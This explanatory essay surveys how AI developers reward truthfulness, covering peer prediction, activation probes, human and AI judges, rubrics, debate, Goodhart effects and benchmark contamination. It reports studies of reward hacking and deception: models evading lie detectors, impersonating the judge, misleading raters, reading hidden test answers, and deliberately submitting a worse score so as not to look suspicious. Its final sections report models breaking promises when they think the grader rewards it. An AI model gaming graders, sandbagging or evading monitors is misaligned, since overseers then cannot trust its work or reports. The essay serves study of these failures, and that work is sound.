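Peer prediction, a method from economics, pays people for reports that help predict other people's reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a version in 2005. Suppose half of all claims are true, and two checkers each reach the right verdict 80% of the time, independently. If the first checker finds a claim true, the chance that the second does too is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The scheme therefore converts the first checker's report into a forecast of the chance that the second will say "true", which is 68% if the first says "true" and 32% if the first says "false". It then scores this forecast against the second checker's report.

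If the second checker is honest, the first gets an expected Brier score of 0.218 by being honest and 0.347 by lying, where lower is better. But if both always say "true", each scores (0.68 − 1)² = 0.102, which is better than the honest score. The same problem arises with the model that gives every question the same answer. Later schemes fix it by subtracting the agreement expected between reports on unrelated questions, so that constant answers gain nothing. They do not fix misconceptions that the checkers share, which are a particular risk when both are copies of one model.

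In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to be less truthful, then used peer prediction to restore most of the lost truthfulness. The model that computed the rewards had only 0.135 billion parameters. The result suggests that a weak grader can be useful if it measures how well answers predict each other instead of judging them directly.

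The Martingale score measures confirmation bias by how well a model's starting belief predicts the change in that belief after reasoning. Let b₀ be the stated probability before reasoning and b₁ the probability after it. Zhonghao He and colleagues (2025) fit a straight line to many such pairs:

b₁ − b₀ = c + s·b₀

The slope s should be 0. If s is 0.2 and c is −0.1, a belief of 90% tends to rise by 8 points and a belief of 10% tends to fall by 8, which is confirmation bias. According to *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, models with more of this bias did worse at forecasting events and at academic review.

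The score would be easy to exploit if it were the only reward. A model has a slope of 0 if it never changes its beliefs or if it adds random noise to them.

### Reading truth from a model's activations

Researchers have also tried to bypass a model's answers and find out what it represents internally. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wrote each yes-or-no question in two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". They recorded the model's activations (the numbers its network computes) for both, and trained a simple probe to turn them into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. The training used no labels. It minimised

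[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that properties other than truth also satisfy this formula. A probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". It outputs 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. When the researchers added one of two random words to each question, probes often learned to detect the word. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, probes often learned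 to predict her opinion.

The formula of Burns and colleagues can also pick out what a human would think instead of what is true, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge arises here too. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which introduced the problem, describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief replaces the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. A "direct translator" would report that the diamond is gone, while a "human simulator" would report that it is safe, because a person watching the screen would think so. Both give consistent and confident answers, so the formula cannot tell them apart.

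Probes trained with labels have done better in tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with examples of honest and dishonest statements. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests. They still did not consider it a robust defence. The probe also detects deception rather than falsehood, so it could miss honest mistakes.

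If developers reward a model for satisfying a probe, the model can become more honest or change its activations or wording so that the probe no longer detects its lies. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave found that training with GRPO could produce models that evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught enough lies, or the penalty for drifting from the starting model was strong enough, the models learned to be honest.

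*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque and colleagues, found similar results in coding tasks where models could cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. Some models learned to add a justification for the cheating that made the probe score it as honest. Even when the probe was not used to penalise models, their activations drifted during reinforcement learning, which made the probe less reliable. The probe in *Honesty Is a Race* had the same weakness on single puzzles. Leaving a probe out of the reward removes the incentive to fool it, but developers still need fresh examples with known answers to check that it works.

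## Human and AI judges of open-ended claims

Developers can test a probe or a majority vote on questions with known answers. Claims about what caused a war, whether a reform worked or how well a leader governed have no answer key, so a person or a model has to judge each answer. Developers use four main kinds of grader.

| Grader | What the judge sees | What the judge returns | How it becomes a reward |
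|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | The question and one or two answers, sometimes with source material | A verdict or a preference | A reward model learns to predict these judgements and scores new answers |
| One AI judge | The question, the answer and grading instructions | A verdict or a mark | The mark itself, often averaged over several attempts |
| Rubric | The same, plus a list of criteria | A yes or no for each criterion | The weighted share of criteria met |
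| Debate | The question and an exchange between two models | A winner | Each debater's share of the votes |

### Human approval

Raters usually compare two answers, A and B. If a reward model gives them scores r_A and r_B, the standard method fits the scores so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When 75% of raters prefer A, its score is higher than the alternative's by ln 3, or about 1.10. The formula does not depend on whether A is true. If three quarters of hurried readers prefer a confident but wrong account of a war's causes to a hedged and correct one, the wrong account still scores about 1.10 higher.

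In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on a reward of this kind. In one task, raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, given the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the other, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could count the raters' mistakes.

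The rewards imitated human judgement. For the passages, the researchers used either a general reward model based on chatbot users' preferences or a specific one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
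|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong answers were. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' few tests. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort on their part does not explain the result. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often.

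The models had seven billion parameters, and the result is now disputed. Other researchers examined the code in 2025 and reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The numbers are therefore better evidence that a poor imitation of human judgement can reward persuasion than that ordinary training on human approval usually does.

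### Professional fact-checkers

Journalists and fact-checkers have more time and expertise than most raters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found significant problems in almost half of the answers.

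Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on false claims in circulation. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about claims they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months they found 39 major errors. For example, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real.

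Every model that had accepted the picture corrected itself after the article appeared. Other errors persisted. Grok later withdrew a quotation it had invented and attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT and supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Full Fact published the number of errors without the number of questions, so the trial does not give an error rate.

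The corrected answers often cited Full Fact's own articles. If a developer rewarded agreement with those articles, a model could earn much of the reward by finding them. This would help users once the articles were published, but the false claims spread before then.

In October, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* presented the first results of a more systematic benchmark. Every day for ten weeks, the charity's team put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They compared the replies by hand with prepared answers, using five criteria:

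- factuality, which covers accurate claims and a fair account of the evidence;
- transparency about sources and uncertainty;
- timeliness;
- consistency over time and across different wordings;
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures as current, or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, chatbots clearly failed on consistency, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

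Daily repetition matters because a model's output is partly random and its search results can change. A chatbot that is right on 80% of days would have an 80% chance of passing a one-day test. Consistent answers can still be wrong, for example if a chatbot quotes last year's benefit rate every day. A chatbot should also change its answer when the rate changes, so not every inconsistency is an error.

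### A single AI judge

Hand annotation is too slow to score the millions of answers in a long training run, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *Introducing NewsBench* describes how the startup Forum AI adjusted its AI judges of news answers until they agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time. That level of agreement may be good enough for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't show how the judges would perform on answers from a model trained on their scores.

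Research in 2025 and 2026 found that AI judges often favour longer answers, a confident tone, the answer they read first, or writing that resembles their own. Averaging a judge's repeated votes reduces only the random part of its error. If it accepts a particular false claim 90% of the time, its average vote will be about 0.9 whether it is asked eight times or eight hundred.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how a model can learn to exploit such errors during training. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw each problem and the model's written solution, but not its private reasoning or the answer key. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers used the answer key only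 to measure accuracy.

The reward kept rising, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or another participant, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Two simple remedies made matters worse. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the model learned to exploit the judge faster. When the model had to set out its solution in numbered steps, accuracy peaked at a lower level and fell quickly. In mathematics, a developer can at least see accuracy fall and go back to an earlier version of the model, but for open-ended claims there is no accuracy curve to show when to stop training.

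### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the overall mark with a list of narrower questions, such as whether an answer about a war mentions the main competing explanations. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 set of medical conversations. A language model can also write them for each question, often working from a good reference answer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 on medical and scientific questions generally found that specific criteria made a better reward than a single overall mark. With specific criteria, the judge is less easily swayed by style, and a developer can see which criterion produced a score.

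The judge can still misread a criterion, and a model can learn to meet a criterion's wording without serving its purpose. A stock sentence such as "historians disagree about this" may satisfy a criterion about uncertainty even when historians agree. An answer that meets every criterion but adds three false claims also gets full marks unless the rubric penalises errors, and a judge can penalise only the errors it recognises.

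### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes helping the judge recognise errors by having two models defend different answers and criticise each other's arguments. The judge then picks a winner. Qiu and colleagues analyse debate as a form of coherence optimisation, but in the 2018 proposal the reward comes from a judge outside the exchange.

The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps, far more than the judge can check. The honest debater says which half contains the error, and the opponent has to defend the result of that half. After ten halvings, only one step is left, which the judge can check.

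The best-known early evidence comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters could read a story that the judge could not, and argued for different answers to a question about it. AI judges picked the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without one. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%. Judges without a debate saw none of the story, whereas the debaters could quote it, so the gain combines the benefit of hearing both sides with the benefit of seeing some of the evidence.

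Debates have given weaker results when no text is hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges who started with a belief about the subject. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about 10 little-known scientific and technological developments, and had about half of the judges start from a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended the statements in three short turns each.

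Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates, which is still only moderately better than a coin toss. It did not improve when a single adviser argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions. The judges' accuracy on related statements that the debate had not covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4% after the debates, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

AI judges started out much more accurate than human judges and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. A weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved on their starting accuracy. When AI judges of the same type discussed a case, those in the minority changed their answer more often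 when they were right than when they were wrong. In diverse panels, they changed it more often when they were wrong.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

Halving an argument works only if the honest debater can find the error. Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can present a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to identify the faulty step. The judge cannot reject all such arguments, because a long, correct argument would look the same.

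Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and a second model, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then labels one of these probabilities too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches one simple enough for the judge to assess.

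The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. If a 100-step argument probably contains one mistake, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right. To beat those estimates, the prover would have to know more than the estimator about which steps are sound.

The guarantee applies only to stable claims, meaning those where small errors in the estimates do not change the answer. In the 100-step argument, small errors can change the answer. If the steps are independent and each has a 99% chance of being sound, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being sound. If each has a 99.99% chance, the whole argument has a 99% chance. Few estimators could reliably tell 99% from 99.99%. It is unclear how many disputed claims about history or policy are stable.

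### Training with debate

In the same mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues added a critic, using the same model that was learning to solve the problems. The critic read each solution and argued against it, and the judge saw both texts before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training on the true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The more useful result is that accuracy then stayed close to its peak, because a developer without an answer key would not have needed to guess when to stop.

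The critic could still manipulate the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer texts and won almost every debate, until the researchers set limits of 50 to 150 words. These limits also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Because the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, it learned to attack correct solutions too, even when it was instructed to confirm them.

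With a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the standard judge, which suggests that extra rounds can partly compensate for a weak judge. But the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

A separate test showed that it can be hard to persuade a judge of the truth. The researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever it was. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions correctly when it gave the verdict itself.

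In parallel experiments on easier mathematics, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that debate training improved accuracy, but the critics in these experiments got better at deceiving the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems before training, and think this is why they artificially limited the length of the model's reasoning. Both sets of experiments used questions with one right answer. Where no answer is clearly right, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

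### Two judges of the remote-work claim

The everyday sentence "remote work lowers productivity" lacks the narrow specification that made the earlier version checkable. A model might answer that full-time home working cut output by about 4% (interval 1% to 7%) in trials with support staff, that these trials provide little evidence about engineers, and that remote work probably lowers productivity overall. Two careful judges might grade this answer as follows.

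| Criterion | Weight | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the size of the effect and its uncertainty | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| States which workers the trials covered | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Warns that other jobs may differ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reaches a conclusion that fits the evidence | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Judges A and B agree on every fact. Judge A considers the evidence on support staff the best available and accepts a hedged conclusion from it, but Judge B thinks the answer should have covered only support staff, because most people who work from home do other jobs.

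The average reward is 0.85. If the model had left out its overall conclusion, Judge B would have given the last three points, but Judge A might have withheld them for not answering the question. The average would then still be 0.85, so GRPO would not favour either answer. A third judge would break the tie, but training would then depend on which judge the developer chose.

In a debate, one model would defend the sentence and another would deny it. If the first falsely claimed that output fell by 12%, the second could easily refute it by quoting the trials. But both can also argue from true statements. The first can cite the 4% fall, and the second can reply that no trial included engineers. Judge A votes for the first debater and Judge B for the second, so each debater earns 0.5. A reader of the exchange learns that the dispute is about whether support staff can represent remote workers in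 general, but the reward does not contain that information.

A developer could record the disagreement by keeping the marks for each criterion. Both judges award seven of the points and they dispute the other three, so the score ranges from 0.7 to 1. Training on only the undisputed points would avoid rewarding one judge's opinion, but it would give the model no guidance on the conclusion, which is probably what a manager wanted to know.

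Another option is to have the model predict the share of judges who would accept the sentence. The developer then scores the forecast against the verdict of a randomly chosen judge, using the Brier score (lower is better). The model gets the best expected score by reporting the share accurately. If six out of ten judges would accept the sentence, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a forecast of 1. But this method rewards the model for predicting the judges' opinions even when they are wrong.

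## How optimisation makes benchmarks and rewards misleading

All of these judges, tests and answer keys are sometimes wrong. An error that affects one answer in a thousand hardly changes an average score, but it can decide which answer scores highest. Because optimisation searches for high scores, it can turn a rare error into a common one. Developers optimise when they choose among existing models as well as when they train a model to score higher.

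### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and the goal it stands for.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If twenty models take the same factual quiz, the winner probably knows more than most of the others but probably also made some lucky guesses. Choosing the winner therefore selects for luck as well as knowledge.

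Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes answers outside the range in which anyone has observed the proxy. Suppose ordinary answers have up to five references, and those with more references are more accurate. A grader that extends this pattern will give its highest marks to an answer with fifty. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The grader may have fitted a simple rule that is roughly right only in the ordinary range. Or the relationship itself may change, for instance where a model runs out of real references and starts inventing them.

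In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy, or something connected to it, without changing the goal. For example, being careful tends to make writers give exact figures and get their facts right. Telling a model to give exact figures may make it write "2,104,154 inhabitants" instead of "about two million", but it doesn't make the model more careful. Similarly, people who know an answer tend to sound sure, and raters approve of answers that sound sure. If training makes every answer sound sure, approval rises but can no longer be used to tell which answers rest on knowledge.

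Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. A company that sells vitamins could publish web pages supporting its health claims, knowing that a claim checker will find them. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a "cobra effect", in which the reward itself creates the motive to game it. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a model rewarded for supported claims could publish its own evidence if it can edit websites.

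*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to handle, because Bayes' theorem can correct for it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

### How much of a gain is real

The correction for regressional Goodhart starts from

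M = G + E

where G is a model's true accuracy, M is its measured accuracy, and E is an error that is independent of G and averages zero. If G and E are normally distributed, a model that scores m has an expected true accuracy of

μ + (m − μ) × V_G/(V_G + V_E)

Here μ is the average accuracy of the candidates, V_G is the variance of their true accuracy and V_E is the variance of the error. When the two variances are equal, half of any lead over the average is real. So if the candidates average 60% and the winner scores 70%, its true accuracy is probably about 65%.

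*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this shortfall is just unavoidable error, and that Goodhart's law should refer to things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection is reasonable here, because the top scorer is still the best choice and choosing it raises true accuracy. But the post acknowledges that the size of the shortfall can be surprising, even when a proxy and a goal are highly correlated.

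None of the lead is real if the candidates are equally good. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints (copies of a model from different stages of training), each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests them on 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) = 1.58 percentage points

On average, the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best checkpoint will therefore score about 53%, a spurious gain of 3 points. Checkpoints from the same training run tend to get the same questions right, so their errors are not independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the spurious gain falls by half, to about 1.5 points. If the developer retests the best checkpoint on new questions, the gain disappears on average.

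An inflated score also distorts the next comparison. Suppose the developer trains the winning checkpoint further and measures the improvement on the same 1,000 questions. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) shows that the measured gain differs from the gain on fresh questions by

O_C − O_P

where O_P is the amount by which the old questions overstate the accuracy of the chosen checkpoint, and O_C is the same amount for the updated model. If O_P is 3 points and the updated model keeps 1 point of that luck, a true gain of 2 points will look like no gain at all. This bias protects the developer from accepting useless updates but also hides some useful ones. If the developer trained the update on the test questions, O_C could exceed O_P and the bias would run the other way.

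### How benchmark scores rise without better models

Selection has affected Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known public rankings. The site shows visitors two anonymous answers, asks which is better and converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, their scores differed by 17 points.

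The site's operators disputed the paper's conclusions. New votes after publication would gradually remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of anything a company had learned from private tests about what voters like. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than 30%. Since the votes record preference, learning what voters like does not necessarily make a model more truthful.

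Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, raises scores in another way. If a model has an accuracy of *a* on new questions and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the test, its score is

c + (1 − c)a

With *a* = 60% and *c* = 20%, the score is 68%. The memorised answers may all be true, but they are no longer a fair sample of what the model knows. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular school mathematics benchmark. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, although the leading models showed little sign of the effect.

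Memorising errors in an answer key teaches a model to make false statements. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contained errors. If the answer key marked the true answer wrong on all of these questions, a model that always gave the true answer would score 93.5%. A higher score would therefore be evidence that a model had learned errors in the key rather than become more truthful.

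Wrong answer keys matter more as a benchmark approaches saturation, the point at which the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and models answer 90% of the other questions correctly. Of every 1,000 questions, models are then marked wrong on 95 with correct keys and 50 with wrong keys, so about a third of their apparent failures are errors in the key. Removing the questions that models get right makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong keys. Artificial Analysis faced this risk when it removed easy questions from AA-Omniscience in October 2026.

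OpenAI found a similar concentration in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software fixes, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark). Models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Further gains would therefore have depended partly on knowing what the faulty tests expected.

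AI agents can now look for the answers during a test, and a cheating agent's score may look unremarkable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two recent cases. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The second case comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

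### Private, fresh and rewritten questions

Keeping questions private makes memorisation harder, but it does not prevent selection. A developer who submits 20 equally good checkpoints to a private test of 1,000 questions and publishes the best score gets the same 3-point gain. Benchmark operators can limit submissions, publish every result or use a second private set for the final score. The questions are also not fully private when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives each question during the test.

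Questions written after a model's training ended, such as new forecasting questions, cannot have leaked into its training data. Their difficulty varies from one set to the next, so a fair comparison requires retesting older models on each new set, which adds expense.

Rewriting old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In mathematics, changing the numbers changes the answer, so a model that has memorised only the old answer will fail. Rewriting is less useful for factual questions, because a model that learned who was president in 1995 from a leaked test will also know the answer to a reworded version. It can show that a model depends on the exact wording, but not how much the model knows about subjects the test leaves out. It can also introduce mistakes, for example if the new wording changes the question but the answer key stays the same.

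### The over-optimisation curve

During training, the proxy and the true reward often rise together before they diverge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in an artificial setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They defined the true reward as the score given by a large "gold" reward model, so they could track it at every stage. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's judgements, then optimised a language model against the proxies.

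They measured optimisation by the distance *d* between the optimised model and the starting one. Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which averages, over the new model's answers, the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. The gold score rose by

best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Roughly, α describes how fast the true reward improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement.

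For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Under best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, with a gain of 1, and returns to its starting level at *d* = 4, while the proxy score keeps rising. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 148 answers per question and the whole gain is lost at about 24 million.

Larger proxies, trained on more data, allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Penalising distance from the starting model worked much like stopping early, because it did not improve the best gold score available at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do.

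These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but Kenton and colleagues found a curve of the same shape when they trained a Gemini model against an AI judge, and their model did manipulate the judge.

### Why a distance penalty can fail

A penalty on distance helps only if large errors in the reward are hard to reach. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, shows that such a penalty can fail to give any protection when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough for the penalty to keep the model from reaching them.

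Suppose the starting model's answers have a 1/t² chance of scoring above t, for any t above 1, and that the highest scores come from errors in the grader. A new model gives an answer that scores above 10,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before. The starting model gave such answers once in 100 million attempts. They now add more than 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 points to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only

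0.01 × ln(0.01/0.00000001) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.13

A still more extreme model could score above a million on one answer in a thousand, which would raise its average score by more than 1,000 points with a KL divergence of only 0.02. Because the reward can rise as the KL divergence falls, a stronger penalty does not solve the problem. The other 99.9% of answers are unchanged, so the model has become no more truthful.

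With thin tails, such as when the chance of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same 100-point gain has a KL divergence of about 100, so a moderate penalty can prevent it. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they tested were consistent with thin tails. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 cannot produce this failure, because no answer can earn more than 1. It can still reward a wrong answer, which the model may then learn to repeat.

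### Optimising the prompt

Over-optimisation can occur without changing a model's parameters. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had one model attempt tasks while another read the attempts and their rewards and revised the instructions. In one test, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, for example in a block of data about the question. The model was rewarded for choosing the hinted answer when there was a hint and the correct answer otherwise. In another test, a model earned rewards for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the simulated user trusted AI.

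Optimising the instructions generally increased reward hacking and lowered the true reward, but the new instructions often described the hack explicitly. When another model deleted those passages, hacking decreased and the true reward rose, while the proxy reward fell. Models that learned the same hacks through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their reasoning.

The researchers chose tasks with known loopholes. For the results on deleting passages, they also encouraged the optimiser to look for hacks and told the editing model which hack to remove. The experiment is therefore better evidence that written instructions make hacking easier to find and undo than that prompt optimisation usually causes hacking.

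### Do models learn to please the grader?

A model may earn high scores because it does what developers want or because it does what it thinks the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what developers want, nobody can tell which explanation is correct just by observing the model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, and they measure it by changing those beliefs.

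They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that favoured single quotation marks in code and users who favoured double ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both styles work equally well in Python, so the copies have no practical reason to differ. The researchers compared

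R(grader prefers single, users double) − R(grader prefers double, users single)

where R is the share of programs that use mostly single quotation marks. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. Documents about the grader alone would not have been enough, because a model might assume that users wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

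They then examined four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or fictional European laws. Behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

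Another test measured the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded task completion and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted task completion. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

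| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so later training did not simply make the model less honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. A model like this could do well on a truthfulness benchmark and still make false statements where it expected the grader to reward them.

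These were unreleased checkpoints, so the figures do not describe the released version of o3. Later checkpoints might also have absorbed the documents better or had more time to recall them while reasoning. The researchers examined such explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the trend.

They also tested models that others had trained to hack rewards. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

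In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a training-course project on a model with a different training history, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that any training with verifiable rewards produces reward-seeking.

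### Why varied training might matter

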